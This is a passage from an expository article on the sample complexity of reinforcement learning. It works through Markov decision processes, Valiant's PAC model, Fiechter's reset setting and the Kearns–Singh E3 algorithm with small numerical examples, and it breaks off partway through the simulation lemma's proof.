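# Sample complexity of reinforcement learning: from Valiant's learnability to the bounds of Kearns, Singh and Kakade

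## Markov decision processes and what it costs to learn one

Reinforcement learning is learning to act by trial and error. A learner, usually a computer program, takes an action, sees what happens, sometimes receives a reward, and acts again. Its sample complexity is the amount of experience it needs before it acts nearly as well as possible. Theorists prove upper and lower bounds on this amount. An upper bound is a number of steps that is enough for a given algorithm in any environment of a certain size, and a lower bound is a number of steps below which no algorithm can guarantee success.

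The question of sample complexity came to reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where the learner studies labelled examples and then labels new ones. Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), explains why reinforcement learning is harder. The learner isn't given a training set, because its observations depend on its actions. It observes only the immediate reward, although its goal is a large total in the long run. Training also has no clear end, so time spent exploring often reduces the reward it collects.

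### The model

Most of the theory concerns one kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner is in one of S states, picks one of A actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state. The environment draws the next state at random according to fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a robot finding its way through a building, the state is its location, the actions are steps north, south, east and west, and the reward is 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. Restricting rewards to the range 0 to 1 loses no generality, since any bounded rewards can be shifted and scaled to fit.

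A complete description of the transitions is a table with one probability for each combination of state, action and next state, or S²A entries. A small example that will recur has S = 10 and A = 2, so its table has 200 entries, none of which the learner knows at the start.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can use memory of the past or randomness, but Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in the textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning* that neither helps when the MDP is known. Some single rule that assigns one fixed action to each state is the best from every starting state. The small example has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules.

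Comparing policies requires a single number that summarizes all future rewards. The usual method is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and add up the results. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in this case, so people treat 1/(1−γ) as the horizon H, the number of future steps that matter. Others add up the rewards from only the first H steps, without discounting. Langford, in the encyclopedia entry *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the two approaches are not precisely equivalent but that similar theorems hold for both, with slightly altered algorithms.

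A policy's expected discounted total reward from a given state can be as large as H. Multiplying it by 1−γ, or dividing it by H if the horizon is finite, gives a weighted average reward between 0 and 1. From here on, "value" means this scaled quantity, so a value of 0.7 is equivalent to earning a reward of 0.7 on every step.

### Value iteration on three states

If the learner knew the whole table, it would only need to compute the best policy. An example is a hillside with three states (low, middle and top), two actions (rest and climb) and γ = 0.9.

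- Low: resting pays 0.2 and the learner stays put. Climbing pays nothing and leads to the middle.
- Middle: nothing pays. Climbing reaches the top with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends with a fall to the bottom. Resting means sliding back down.
- Top: resting pays 1 and the learner stays. Climbing on leads over the edge and back to low, for nothing.

The optimal values V satisfy the Bellman equation, V(s) = max_a [(1−γ)·r(s,a) + γ·(expected V of the next state)], where r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Value iteration solves it by starting with all values at zero and repeatedly putting the current values into the right-hand side to get new ones.

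| Round | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.116 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.166 | 0.344 |
| limit | 0.719 | 0.799 | 1.000 |

The reward at the top spreads back one state per round, reaching the middle in round 2 and the bottom in round 3. At the bottom, climbing (0.9 × 0.0612 = 0.0551) is then worth slightly more than resting (0.0542). Resting there forever would be worth 0.2, compared with 0.719 for climbing.

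Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Scaled values start out wrong by at most 1, so after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ, and 22 rounds bring it below 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the estimated values of the actions are off by e, the policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to 2e/(1−γ), here 20e. Small estimation errors can therefore cause large losses over a long horizon, and much of the work in later proofs goes into limiting these losses.

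Now suppose the learner does not know the 0.6. A rough estimate would do here, because climbing is the better choice from the bottom as long as the climb from the middle succeeds more than about 6% of the time. But a learner that tries the second climb three times has a 0.4³ chance, about 6%, of falling every time. If it then estimates the chance of success from those tries alone, it gets zero, settles for resting at the bottom, and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. So it needs a rule for how many tries are enough.

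### Accuracy, confidence and a coin

A guarantee has two parameters. The accuracy ε is how far the value of the learner's policy may fall below the best possible value, and the failure probability δ limits the chance that the guarantee fails because the learner happened to see unrepresentative data. Sources differ on where the accuracy must hold. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) counts a policy as ε-optimal only if it is within ε of the best value for every state and action, while the course notes *Certainty Equivalence* use a weaker requirement that averages over the states in which the learner may start.

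The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent draws of a quantity between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same bound applies to the probability that it falls short by t or more.

To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, we can flip it n times and call it biased if more than 55% of the flips are heads. This gives the wrong answer only if the observed share of heads differs from the true probability by at least 0.05, which happens with probability at most e^(−0.005n). To keep the probability of error at most δ = 0.05, 600 flips are enough. In general, if the two coins' probabilities of heads differ by Δ, 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ² flips are enough.

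Order notation keeps the fastest-growing part of a formula and drops the rest. O(f) means at most a constant times f, Ω(f) means at least a constant times f, and a tilde, as in Õ(f), means that logarithms are dropped too. In this notation, the coin needs on the order of 1/Δ² flips, or 1/0.1² = 100, which leaves out a factor of 6. The average of 25 flips typically misses the truth by 0.1, as much as the whole gap, so no rule can be reliable with only a handful of flips. The 100 is therefore not just the result of a loose inequality.

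The number of flips depends much more on the accuracy required than on the confidence. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the 600 flips to about 1,400, while cutting the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 raises them to about 60,000. Because the number of flips grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, testing many coins adds few flips per coin. An MDP with S = 10 states and A = 2 actions has 20 state-action pairs, each with its own unknown probabilities. To be right about 20 coins at once, a learner can limit each test's failure probability to at most δ/20. With δ at 5%, that takes about 1,200 flips per coin, only twice as many as before. This is the source of the log(SA/δ) term, which appears in almost every bound in the field but is hidden by order notation.

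### Converting published bounds

Kakade scales values to lie between 0 and 1 and remarks that the literature rarely does so for discounted problems. He objects that unscaled values can be as large as the horizon, 1/(1−γ), so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the range when the horizon is 1 and a thousandth when it is 100. Bounds on unscaled values contain extra factors of the horizon because a fixed error is a stricter requirement when the horizon is longer.

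Unscaled accuracy equals scaled accuracy times H. For example, Agarwal and colleagues give a bound for learning from a simulator which, without constants and logarithms, is SA·H³/ε² samples, with ε unscaled. Replacing ε by εH gives SA·H/ε², with ε now scaled. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and a scaled accuracy of 0.1, the unscaled accuracy is 1, and both forms give 20,000 samples. Putting 0.1 into the unscaled formula would give 2 million, which is the bound for a scaled accuracy of 0.01.

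### Three ways to get data

How much experience a learner needs depends heavily on how it may collect it. Kakade distinguishes three arrangements.

In the hardest setting, the learner gets one unbroken stream of experience. It starts in some state, acts, and continues from whatever state it reaches. To try an action again in a given state, it must first find its way back there.

Learning from a stream of experience is easier with restarts, which return the learner to a starting state or to one drawn from a fixed distribution. A common version is the episodic setting, in which the learner restarts after every H steps.

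The simulator, or generative model, gives the learner the freest access. The learner names any state and action, without having to reach that state first, and receives a sampled next state and the reward. Kakade considers this kind of access natural where engineers have a physical simulator of a system, or a compact model of it that is easy to sample from but hard to compute with exactly. Any guarantee for a stream also holds for a simulator, because the learner can query the simulator at the state it just returned, but a guarantee for a simulator need not hold for a stream.

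*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers learning from recorded data, which it calls offline learning, alongside the online and simulator settings. The learner cannot choose its data, so much depends on the quality of the recording. Kakade mentions an autonomous helicopter whose designers first had a pilot fly it by remote control. The pilot's skill gave them data from kinds of flight they could not have recorded otherwise.

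How the learner gets its data also determines what is counted. With a simulator, it is the number of calls, and with restarts, it is often the number of episodes. Learning from an unbroken stream has no natural end, so Kakade counts the time steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than optimal, and calls this number the sample complexity of exploration. Others measure regret, the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy.

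### The combination lock

An MDP called the combination lock clearly shows the difference between learning from a simulator and learning from a stream of experience. It is a chain of n states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action returns the learner to the start. The only reward is for the right action in the last state, so the learner must make n correct choices in a row before it sees any reward.

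Suppose the learner chooses between two actions at random. Let E(n) be the average number of steps until it makes n correct choices in a row. It must first make n−1 correct choices in a row, then take one more step, which sends it back to the start half the time. So E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2E(n−1) + 2. Since E(1) = 2, E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For n = 20 that is 2,097,150 steps. With four actions it is about 1.5 trillion.

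A learner that records the results of its actions needs far fewer steps. In a state where it does not yet know the right action, it tries one. A wrong action sends it to the start, and it walks back through the states it has solved and takes the other action. A wrong try in the k-th state takes k steps, counting the walk back. In the worst case the learner guesses wrong in every state and needs 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps for the mistakes plus 20 for the correct moves, or 230 in total. With four actions the worst case is 650. A learner with a simulator can query each state directly, so with two actions it finds the whole combination in 20 calls, one for each state.

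A very common method, ε-greedy exploration, comes close to acting at random. The learner takes the action that currently looks best, except that with some small probability ε (a different quantity from the accuracy) it picks one at random. Until it has seen a reward, all actions look equally good, so it has no reason to move forward. Langford states as a theorem that for some MDPs the number of exploration steps this strategy needs grows like A to the power S.

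A small reward for moving the wrong way makes exploration much slower. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) describes a chain with a reward of 0.1 for stepping backwards at the start. An ε-greedy learner soon finds this reward and comes to prefer stepping backwards in every state. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it moves forward with probability 0.05 in each state, so it needs on the order of 10²⁶ steps to make 20 forward moves in a row.

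The result also holds when a wrong action doesn't send the learner back to the start. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a learner that takes a wrong action can no longer succeed in that episode and starts again in the next. With 20 steps, choosing actions at random takes about a million episodes on average to succeed, while a learner that remembers its mistakes needs at most 21, because each failed episode rules out one wrong action.

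Unlike most environments, the lock involves no chance, so the note-keeping learner needs to try each action only once in each state. Suppose instead that the right action works only 95% of the time and otherwise sends the learner back. Being sent back no longer proves that an action was wrong, so the learner has to try each action repeatedly, as with the coin. Each try in the twentieth state requires reaching that state again. Even if the learner knew every right action along the way, it would get there without being sent back only about 38% of the time.

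## Valiant's definition of learning and its first transfer to decisions

Theorists first worked out how many examples are enough for a simpler learner, one that doesn't act but uses examples, such as pictures of dogs, to form a rule for recognizing more of them. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined what it means for such a learner to succeed. Theorists studying exploration later adopted this definition and a counting argument from the same paper.

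For Valiant, a machine has learned a task if it acquired the program for it by any means other than explicit programming. In *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Leslie Gabriel Valiant* (Kearns, 2017), he recalled reading economists and philosophers on probability and finding no account of when a learner has enough data and enough computation. When he presented his paper at a conference, a sympathetic colleague asked him, "Are you serious?" Valiant said the interest of the paper was in the definition.

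### Two routines and one parameter

A concept in this model is a yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no variables. Suppose a robot has to recognize rooms it can work in. The variables are whether the room has a lamp, a window and a leak, and the concept is "(lamp or window) and no leak". An example may leave some variables blank, and then it counts as positive only if the concept holds for every way of filling in the blanks.

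The learner has two sources of information. A routine called EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a random positive example, here a usable room. Nature determines how often each kind of room comes up, and the learner doesn't know these frequencies. With the other routine, ORACLE, the learner describes a room and finds out whether it is usable. Valiant suggests that a human expert or a database of past observations could serve as ORACLE.

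He chose these routines to avoid giving the teacher too much power or too little. A teacher who could pick the sequence of examples could encode the program in it, which would be programming rather than learning. But a learner with only ORACLE may have to search blindly. If a single setting of 20 variables makes the concept true, finding it can take about a million questions.

One number, h, controls both how often the learner may fail and how much it may miss. A class of programs is learnable if one algorithm works for every program f in the class and every distribution of examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, it must return a program g from the same class that

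- never accepts anything f rejects, and
- rejects at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples, weighted by how often EXAMPLES produces them.

The running time must be polynomial in h, n and the size of f. With h = 100, the learner must succeed 99% of the time and miss at most 1% of the usable rooms. Valiant notes that separate parameters for these two requirements would be more precise, and that he forbids false positives only because the classes he studies can be learned without them.

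The weighting makes the task feasible. The learner doesn't need to know about kinds of room that almost never turn up, because they hardly affect its error. If every rare case counted in full, no reasonable number of random examples would be enough.

### The urn lemma

Valiant explains the central lemma with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S kinds in unknown proportions (here S counts kinds of marble, not states). We want to draw enough marbles that, with probability above 99%, the kinds we haven't seen make up less than 1% of the urn. If we replace 99% with 1 − 1/h and 1% with 1/h, then 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough. For h = 100 and 50 kinds, that is 200 × (50 + 4.6), or about 10,900 draws.

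Suppose the draws fail, so that the unseen kinds still make up at least 1% of the urn at the end. They must have made up at least 1% before every draw, since the set of unseen kinds only shrinks. So every draw had at least a 1% chance of turning up a new kind, but this happened fewer than 50 times, because at least one kind is still missing. That is no more likely than getting fewer than 50 heads in 10,900 flips of a coin with a 1% chance of heads, when we would expect 109.

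To bound this chance, take m flips with probability p of heads. A Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability of at most k heads to e^(k−mp)·(mp/k)ᵏ, for k below mp. Setting p = 1/h, m = 2h(S + ln h) and k = S gives

e^(−S − 2 ln h) · 2^S · (1 + (ln h)/S)^S.

Since (1 + x/S)^S is at most eˣ, the last factor is at most h. The whole expression is therefore at most (2/e)^S/h, which is below 1/h. With 50 kinds, (2/e)^S is about 2 in 10 million, so the formula gives more flips than needed. About 6,800 flips are enough to bring the chance of fewer than 50 heads below 1%.

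The lemma is useful outside urns because it assumes only that there are S discoveries to make and that, until all are made, each try has at least a fixed chance of making one. What counts as a discovery changes, but Valiant points out that the lemma still holds if the chance never falls below that minimum, whatever happened before.

A learner exploring an MDP is in a similar position. The small MDP has 20 state-action pairs, so if 100 tries of each were enough, the learner would have only 2,000 useful tries to make. Suppose that, until those are done, each episode has at least a 10% chance of including a useful try. The same proof, with a separate failure probability of 5%, shows that 2 × (2,000 + ln 20)/0.1, or about 40,000 episodes, are enough. Proofs about exploration reuse this step, and much of the rest of each proof shows that a learner with little chance of discovering anything is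 already acting nearly as well as possible.

### Learning by crossing out clauses

The first of the three classes Valiant proves learnable consists of formulas in bounded conjunctive normal form, or k-CNF. Such a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause is an "or" of at most k variables or negated variables. The robot's concept is a 2-CNF formula with the clauses "lamp or window" and "no leak".

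The learner starts with every possible clause and crosses out those that a positive example makes false. With three variables, there are 18 clauses of at most two variables, not counting those that are always true.

| Usable room | Crossed out | Left | The remaining clauses amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp, window | 6 | 12 | lamp and window and no leak |
| lamp only | 3 | 9 | lamp and no leak |
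| window only | 3 | 6 | (lamp or window) and no leak |

After two rooms the learner would still wrongly reject a dry room with a window and no lamp, but the definition permits some mistakes of this kind. The learner never accepts an unusable room, because a clause that belongs to the concept holds in every positive example, so no example can remove it. If dry rooms with a window and no lamp are common, the learner soon meets one, and if they make up less than 1/h of the usable rooms, the definition allows the mistake.

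Every usable room that the current formula rejects removes at least one clause, so the urn lemma applies, with clauses in place of kinds of marble. Valiant bounds the number of clauses by (2n)ᵏ⁺¹, so 2h((2n)ᵏ⁺¹ + ln h) examples are enough, with no calls to ORACLE. For 100 variables, k = 2 and h = 100, this is 1.6 billion examples, far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ possible settings of the variables. Valiant imagines a robot that has such a formula for elephants and could teach it to other robots just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears.

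The other two classes need ORACLE. One contains formulas that are an "or" of several "and" terms, without negations. Whenever the current formula rejects an example, the learner blanks out the example's variables one at a time, asking ORACLE whether the remaining ones still guarantee the concept. The variables it can't blank out form a new term. For a formula with d terms, this takes at most 2h(d + ln h) examples and d·n questions.

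The remaining class allows formulas of any shape in which each variable occurs only once. The learner finds the exact formula without any examples, using on the order of n³ questions. But it needs more powerful oracles, which Valiant doesn't claim are reasonable.

### Two parameters, a name and a simpler bound

Later writers split h into the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ, and usually allow both false positives and false negatives. Servedio (2025) gives the now-standard version in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner receives random examples, each with a correct yes or no label. For every target rule in the class and every distribution over examples, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of examples from that distribution.

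The rule is called "probably approximately correct", or "PAC", though the phrase does not appear in the 1984 paper. Dana Angluin usually gets the credit for it. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, and Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, both shorten "probably approximately correct identification" to "pac-identification".

Angluin and Laird use the example of a customs official who searches every traveller for a while and then settles on a rule for spotting smugglers by their looks. Say the rule may be wrong about 20% of travellers, and the training may fail 2% of the time. If the official chooses among N possible rules, and one of them is perfect, it is enough to search

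m = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

travellers and adopt any rule that fits all of them. With 1,000 rules that takes 55 travellers, and with a million rules only 89.

The proof starts with a rule whose error is above ε. Such a rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm) = δ/N. There are fewer than N such rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is below δ. The bound holds even for the worst rule and distribution, and Haussler notes in *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* that learning curves in actual experiments lie lower.

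In the urn example, a learner that recognizes only the kinds of marble it has seen is choosing among 2⁵⁰ sets of kinds, and this bound gives about 3,900 draws, compared with 10,900 from the urn lemma. For 2-CNF formulas, the bound reduces the number of examples from 1.6 billion to 2.8 million, because Angluin counts at most (2n + 1)ᵏ clauses, here 40,401, and so there are at most 2⁴⁰⁴⁰¹ formulas. The algorithm is the same, so the improvement comes from the proof. But the proof needs examples from one fixed distribution that does not depend on what the learner does. The urn lemma needs only a minimum chance of discovery at each try, so its argument carries over more easily to exploration.

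The bound grows like 1/ε because a single contradiction is enough to discard a rule when every label is correct, whereas telling two coins apart took 1/Δ² flips. If some labels are wrong, even the right rule will disagree with some examples. Angluin and Laird show that the learner can then pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, a bad rule disagrees, on average, with at least a fraction ε(1 − 2η) more of the examples than the right one does. Detecting this gap is like telling two coins apart, so the number of examples grows like 1/ε². With 10% wrong labels, the official choosing among 1,000 rules needs about 900 travellers instead of 55. Transitions in an MDP are also random, so we should expect 1/ε² there too.

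Enough data doesn't mean that learning is feasible. A program with a description of 1,000 bits is one of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so about 7,000 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Servedio points out that, by this reasoning, a polynomial number of examples is enough even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, but the learner still has to find a candidate that fits the examples.

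Valiant argues from cryptography that if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable in polynomial time. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but an attacker without the key can't work out a program that computes it, even approximately, despite being able to obtain the encryption of any message. This attacker is in the same position as a learner who can query an oracle. Valiant also cites a result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that establishes the existence of such unlearnable functions on the assumption that factoring large integers is intractable.

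Small MDPs don't have this difficulty. Once a learner has good estimates of the transition probabilities, value iteration quickly finds a good policy, so the hard part is getting the data.

### What changes when the learner acts

The first step of the short proof fails when the learner's own actions determine what data it gets. In that step, a bad rule is likely to be contradicted because the examples come from the same distribution on which the rule will be judged. The hillside learner that settles for resting at the bottom never sees a contradiction, so with probability 1 it keeps its false belief that the second climb can't succeed.

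The learner also sees rewards instead of correct answers. A labelled example tests every rule in the class at once, which is why N enters the bound only through its logarithm. A reward mainly tests what the learner did. Suppose the learner runs each of the small MDP's 1,024 policies for many episodes and averages each policy's results. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,124 episodes per policy put all the averages within 0.05 of the true values with 95% confidence, so the policy with the best average is within 0.1 of the best. If each episode tested all the policies, 2,124 episodes would be enough in total. Each episode tests only one, so the learner needs about 2.2 million, or 3.7 billion with 20 states. A better method has to use the fact that all these policies share the same few state-action pairs.

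In Valiant's model, the learner is evaluated only after training, so mistakes during training do not count against it. A learner that acts gives up reward when it explores, so a definition of success for such learners must specify whether those losses count.

### Fiechter's reset

Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Valiant's model to learners that act. The learner has no simulator, but it can break off its current sequence of experience at any time and restart from a fixed initial state. It must eventually produce a policy whose expected value from that state is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible.

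Fiechter describes an algorithm that does this for any environment, in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) and the largest reward. So the running time need not grow with the number of policies, which is exponential in the number of states.

The reset restores much of what Valiant's proofs rely on. As long as the learner keeps to one policy, its episodes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like calls to EXAMPLES. The final policy is also judged from the initial state, so training and testing match again. The allowance for rare cases carries over too. If no policy reaches a group of states with probability above ε, ignoring those states lowers the scaled value by at most ε, so the learner can leave them unexplored, like the rarest marbles in the urn. Losses during training don't count, since only the final policy matters.

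With a reset, a learner can also start over. Servedio describes a general way to make any PAC learner more reliable by running it several times and testing the results on fresh examples, and the same method works here. If three independent runs each fail 10% of the time, all three fail only once in a thousand. The learner can then try the three policies from the initial state and keep the best. Without a reset, the second run begins wherever the first ended, which may be a state from which the learner can't return to the initial state.

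But the learner still has to reach distant states on its own, and the guarantee on its policy holds only from the initial state. The arrangement suits a game or a simulated robot better than a machine that can damage itself.

Fiechter (1997), in *Expected Mistake Bound Model for On-Line Reinforcement Learning*, turned to the losses incurred during training. This had a precedent in supervised learning, where Haussler describes a variant of PAC in which the learner updates its rule after every example and is judged by its probability of mislabelling the next one. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so the natural counterpart of a mistake is the reward that the learner loses compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, describe the learner in the 1997 paper as working in trials of constant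 length from a fixed start state, so this version also relies on resets.

A learner that satisfies the 1994 definition comes close to such a guarantee. Suppose it trains for 10,000 episodes with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and then follows the policy it learned. The loss in scaled value is at most 1 in each training episode. In each later episode it is at most 0.1 if training succeeded and at most 1 if it failed, which is less than 0.15 on average. Over a million episodes the expected loss is at most about 158,500, or 0.16 per episode. More episodes alone can't bring this bound below 0.15. To do better, the learner has to go back to training from time to time with smaller ε and δ.

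Many learners cannot reset to a starting state. Kearns and Satinder Singh developed the E3 algorithm for this case, and it learns from a single unbroken stream of experience.

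## The E3 algorithm of Kearns and Singh

E3 stands for Explicit Explore or Exploit. Kearns and Singh (1998) described the algorithm in a manuscript from their time at AT&T Labs, and then in the journal article *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

Until then, theorists who studied learning from a single stream of experience could show that certain learners would eventually act optimally, but not how long this would take. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action in each state without building a model of the environment. Its estimates converge to the true values if the learner visits every state infinitely often. The theorem does not bound the number of steps required or specify how the learner should keep visiting every state. Fiechter's bounds did give a number of steps, but his learner could reset.

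### What to ask of a learner that cannot restart

If the goal is a high average reward per step, without discounting, a learner can't expect to reach a policy's long-run average much faster than the policy itself does, and some policies take a long time. Kearns and Singh illustrate this with two states and a single action, so there is nothing to learn. State 0 gives no reward, and on each step the learner moves from it to state 1 with a small probability, say 0.01. State 1 gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the learner never leaves it. The long-run average is therefore 1, but the learner needs 100 steps on average to reach state 1, and its expected average reward over the first 100 steps is only 0.37. It takes 1,000 steps for the expected average to come within 0.1 of 1.

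Those 1,000 steps are the policy's return mixing time for ε = 0.1. In general, the ε-return mixing time of a policy is the smallest T such that, from any starting state, its expected average reward over T or more steps is within ε of its long-run average.

The usual mixing time measures how long the probabilities of being in each state take to settle down, regardless of the rewards. In the two-state example with ε = 0.1, it is 230 steps, shorter than the return mixing time of 1,000 because the early zero rewards don't affect it. It can also be much longer than the return mixing time. If a robot drifts slowly through a thousand rooms that all give a reward of 0.5, its average reward is correct from the first step, but its location remains predictable for a long time. Kearns and Singh prefer the reward-based version and show that it is never more than polynomially larger than the usual one.

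The best policy can depend on how many steps the learner has. On the hillside from the first section, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 0.2 per step, while climbing gives none until the learner reaches the top. Over two steps resting is better, over three steps the two tie, and over ten steps climbing earns 0.67 per step on average. The climbing policy has a return mixing time of 34 steps for ε = 0.1.

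So the learner has to compete only with policies that mix within some number of steps T. On the hillside, that means matching an average of 0.2 for T = 10 and an average of 1 for T ≥ 34. In the undiscounted case, for any MDP, the learner's actual average reward exceeds that of the best policy with ε-return mixing time at most T, minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps and the computing time this takes are both polynomial in S, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Kearns and Singh treat the number of actions as a constant, but note that the dependence on it is also polynomial. The guarantee covers the reward the learner collects, including during exploration, and not just the expected value of a final policy.

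Kearns and Singh first prove this for MDPs in which every policy has the same long-run average from every starting state. The hillside doesn't meet this condition, because a learner that always rests earns 1 per step if it starts at the top and 0.2 if it starts at the bottom. In general, a learner may make an irreversible move before it can know where the move leads, and no algorithm can guarantee it the rewards in states it can no longer reach. For such MDPs, they measure each policy by its long-run average from its worst starting state. With that change, the theorem holds for all MDPs.

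Discounted reward needs a different guarantee from average reward. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the total weight, so a learner that is still exploring after a thousand steps has lost nearly all the discounted reward it could have had from the start and cannot recover it. With average reward, a long good stretch outweighs a bad beginning. The discounted version of E3 therefore halts after polynomially many steps and outputs a policy whose value from the state where it halted is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible. The bound uses the horizon time instead of the mixing time. The horizon time is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards are worth less than ε. For scaled values this is H·ln(1/ε), or 23 steps in the example with ε = 0.1. Order notation drops the logarithmic factor, leaving H = 10. From here on, H also stands for the mixing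 time T.

The halting guarantee is fairly weak because it covers a single state that the learner doesn't choose. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) contrasts it with the later requirement that a learner act near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. Kakade finds the difference between the two guarantees somewhat artificial. He thinks that mixing does not affect how E3 behaves, and that a version for H-step rewards could just as well halt and return a policy.

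### The algorithm

E3 sorts states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the learner has tried every action there m times, where m is a threshold derived in the proof. It stays known from then on.

In an unknown state, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there, breaking ties at random. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. It involves no planning, and the learner only records the next state and the reward.

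When the learner is in a known state, it plans with a partial model called the known-state MDP. This model contains the known states, with their estimated transition probabilities and rewards, and one extra state that represents all the others. Any transition out of the known states leads to this extra state, which the learner can't leave. The learner runs value iteration twice to make two plans for the next H steps.

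- The exploitation plan gets the highest expected reward in the partial model. The extra state pays nothing, so the plan gains nothing from leaving the known states.
- The exploration plan ignores the real rewards. Only the extra state pays, so the best plan is one that gets out of the known states.

If the exploitation plan is worth at least the optimal value minus ε/2, the learner follows it for H steps, or in the discounted version halts and returns it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan for H steps. Whenever it arrives in an unknown state, it drops the plan and goes back to wandering. (For now, the learner is told the optimal value, and a later step of the argument removes this assumption.)

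Planning takes little computation. Each round of value iteration uses every entry of the transition table once, so in the small example, 10 rounds over 200 entries take about 2,000 multiplications per plan.

For the exploration plan, Kearns and Singh give a reward for every step the learner spends in the extra state, which can favour a quick but unlikely escape from the known states over a slower but likelier one. If only the last of the H steps is rewarded, the plan's value is exactly the probability that the learner has left the known states by then, which is the quantity the proof uses.

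The exploitation plan is pessimistic because it assigns no reward to unknown states. This makes the plan's value a safe underestimate, since a learner that accidentally leaves the known states may find rewards the plan didn't include but can't earn less than zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* presents the algorithm with costs instead of rewards, so its extra state has the highest possible cost on every step.

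### E3 on a three-state lock

In a three-state version of the combination lock, the actions are left and right. The correct sequence is right, left, right, and the last correct action gives a reward of 1 and returns the learner to state 1. Nothing is random, so one try of each action is enough and m = 1. With H = 3, the best possible average reward is 1/3. Suppose the learner breaks ties by going left.

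| Step | State | Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left | back to 1 | wandering |
| 2 | 1 | right | on to 2 | wandering, state 1 becomes known |
| 3 | 2 | left | on to 3 | wandering |
| 4 | 3 | left | back to 1 | wandering |
| 5 | 1 | right | on to 2 | exploration plan |
| 6 | 2 | right | back to 1 | wandering, state 2 becomes known |
| 7 | 1 | right | on to 2 | exploration plan |
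| 8 | 2 | left | on to 3 | exploration plan |
| 9 | 3 | right | reward 1, back to 1 | wandering, state 3 becomes known |

The learner makes its first plan after step 4, when only state 1 is known. No plan that stays there earns any reward. Since 0 is well below 1/3, the learner explores by going right, which is certain to take it out of the known states. After step 6, leaving the known states takes two moves, and the learner plans both together. ε-greedy exploration doesn't do this, because it picks its random actions one at a time. After step 9, the learner knows the whole lock, and its exploitation plan earns a reward of 1 every three steps.

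Suppose the wrong action in state 1 gives a reward of 0.3. After step 4 the exploitation plan is to keep going left, which yields 0.3 per step. With ε = 0.1, the learner accepts any plan that yields more than 1/3 − 0.05 = 0.283, so it keeps going left and never opens the lock. This is within the guarantee because the learner loses only 0.033 per step. If the wrong action gave 0.2, the learner would keep exploring. E3 builds a complete model of the MDP only when a partial model doesn't yield a near-optimal policy.

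### The simulation lemma

When transitions are random, the learner plans with an estimated model, so the proof must show that a plan's value in that model is close to its value in the real one. Kearns and Singh call this result the simulation lemma. It applies to two MDPs with the same states whose transition probabilities and expected rewards each differ by at most α. If α is on the order of (ε/(SH))², the H-step value of any policy differs by at most ε between the two MDPs.

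The natural approach of comparing the probabilities of whole paths is difficult when some transitions are rare. A policy's value is an average over all the paths of H steps it could take, and each path's probability is the product of its H transition probabilities. The product is about right if each factor is off by only a small percentage, but α limits the absolute error. If α = 0.001, an estimate for a transition of probability 0.5 is off by at most 0.2%, but a transition of probability 0.0005 might look three times as likely as it is, and so might every path that uses it.

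The proof therefore sets the rare transitions aside. Call a transition rare if its true probability is at most some threshold β.

1. From any state there are at most S rare transitions, so each step takes one with probability at most βS. Over H steps, the chance of taking at least one is at most βSH. Since no path is worth more than 1, paths with rare transitions contribute at most βSH to the policy's value in the real MDP.
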